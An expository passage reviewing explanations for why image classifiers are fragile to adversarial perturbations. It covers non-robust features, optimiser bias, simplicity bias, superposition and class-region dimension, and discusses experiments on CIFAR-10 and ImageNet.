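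Robustness on a benchmark also doesn't ensure that a network classifies images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched an individual's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other people matched it at least 85% of the time.

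The first result counts less against the classifiers than it seems to, because the average had to be 50%. Whenever two classifiers give different answers and a person must pick one of those answers, exactly one classifier matches. The experiment shows that none of the four matches people clearly better than the others. A fairer experiment tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They matched individual people 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

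### Features that predict the label but are fragile

Standard training leads to 0% robust accuracy, even though much more robust classifiers than today's may be possible. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and co-workers proposed that the cause is in the data. Photographs contain patterns that predict the label on new images but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. A network that uses these patterns is accurate but fragile, much as in the example with 10,000 weak coordinates.

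Their relabelling experiment tested this on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a wrong label, perturbed the image until a standard network output that label, and saved the image with it. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. They then trained a fresh network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels. It was right 63% of the time when the wrong labels were random and 44% when every class always received the label of the next class, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain something that predicts the correct label on ordinary images, so they are not just meaningless quirks of one network.

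The experiment does not show that the data alone is at fault, because optimiser bias predicts the same result. Take $k$ perpendicular training points $x_i$ of length $\sqrt d$, with signed sum $u=\sum_i y_ix_i$. A linear classifier along $u$ gives the wrong label once the attacker moves $x_i$ to $x_i-\eta y_iu$ with $\eta>1/k$. Now store each moved point under the label $-y_i$. The signed sum of the new dataset is

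$$\sum_i(-y_i)(x_i-\eta y_iu)=-u+\eta k\,u=(\eta k-1)\,u,$$

which again points along $u$. The linear classifier with the largest margin on the relabelled data points in this direction, so it classifies every original point correctly. But a robust classifier exists for these points too. The signed sum is a predictive, fragile feature in Ilyas's sense, and the bias of training is what makes the network rely on it.

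The two explanations imply different results when the training changes but the data stays the same. If accuracy depends on the fragile features, any network that ignores them must lose accuracy. If the problem is optimiser bias, a different activation function or finer labels can add robustness without reducing accuracy. Min and Vidal's pReLU activation did this on artificial clusters. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations from which a new network learns nothing useful about ordinary images, so fragile features do not account for every adversarial example.

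### A preference for simple features

In 2020 Harshay Shah and co-workers proposed that networks rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label and ignore the rest. They built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or a truck in the bottom half, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. Shuffling the digits among test images reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made almost no difference.

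If this explanation is right, a network will ignore a robust feature even when that feature predicts the label as well as the fragile one does. In Ilyas's account, by contrast, the network uses fragile features because they add accuracy. Shah and co-workers also found that adversarial training can fail to make the network use the features it ignored.

However, a simple feature need not be fragile. Yang and colleagues found that digits of different classes are much farther apart than CIFAR-10 images of different classes, so the networks in this experiment relied on the digit half, which is probably harder to attack. Simplicity bias explains fragility only where the simplest rule also has a small margin. This happens with the perpendicular clusters, where a nearly linear rule with two distinct neurons separates the classes but is far less robust than a rule with one neuron per cluster.

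### Too many features for the available dimensions

A more recent explanation attributes fragility to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which predicts one of 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. Ordinary images activate only a few features at once, so the overlaps do little harm. But an attacker can slightly activate many features in a combination that never occurs naturally, so that the effects of the overlaps add up.

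A simple linear model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose $M$ features have mutually perpendicular directions in pixel space, and the network stores them as unit vectors spread evenly over $m$ dimensions. The reading for one feature then responds to the worst perturbation $\sqrt{M/m}$ times as strongly as it would if the stored vectors did not overlap. For 1,000 features in 512 dimensions the factor is 1.4, far too small to explain why accuracy falls to zero. With a hundred times as many features as dimensions, the factor is 10, and 99% of the squared sensitivity comes from unrelated features.

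Unlike the other explanations, the model also predicts that the worst perturbation is a mixture of many features unrelated to the target. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives this as the reason adversarial perturbations look like noise. In its experiments on toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. For ResNet-18, the paper tests only whether adversarial training changes superposition, so superposition there could be a by-product of whatever makes the network fragile. This effect of adversarial training resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's feature purification, which removes small amounts of other features from each neuron.

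### Class regions that fill the space

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) attribute fragility to the size of the region that a network assigns to a class. They started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network classified it as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real images of one class vary in about 10. They argue that if the cat region extends in almost every direction, every picture of a dog must lie close to it.

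Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250. For a few classes with the smallest regions, the images produced from noise began to look like horses, dogs or deer.

The correlation may also come from the confidence threshold. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on real test images, so a 90% threshold selects unusually extreme images for them but ordinary ones for standard networks. The geometric argument also doesn't explain why such small changes can fool a network. In Salvatore and colleagues' model, even a region that spreads in all 3,072 dimensions is about 7 away from a random point, while a change of 8/255 in every pixel has a length of only 1.7. The dimension of a class region may be a good measure of fragility, but it does not explain why training produces such regions.

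### Width as a test of the explanations

Superposition and the theorems on optimiser bias predict different effects of network width. If features overlap because a layer has too little room for them, wider layers should reduce the overlaps and make a standard network more robust. The theorems predict that width makes no difference. Extra width did not help in Vardi and colleagues' runs on random data, but it did help in von Berg and colleagues' runs on real images. The result on real images favours superposition or the law of robustness, though the wider networks were also more accurate, so their greater robustness may partly reflect better learning.

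There are few direct tests of optimiser bias on photographs. Both changes that the theory recommends, finer labels and the pReLU, improved robustness on real images. But networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 labels still have 0% accuracy under the standard attack, so most of the fragility on photographs remains after these changes.
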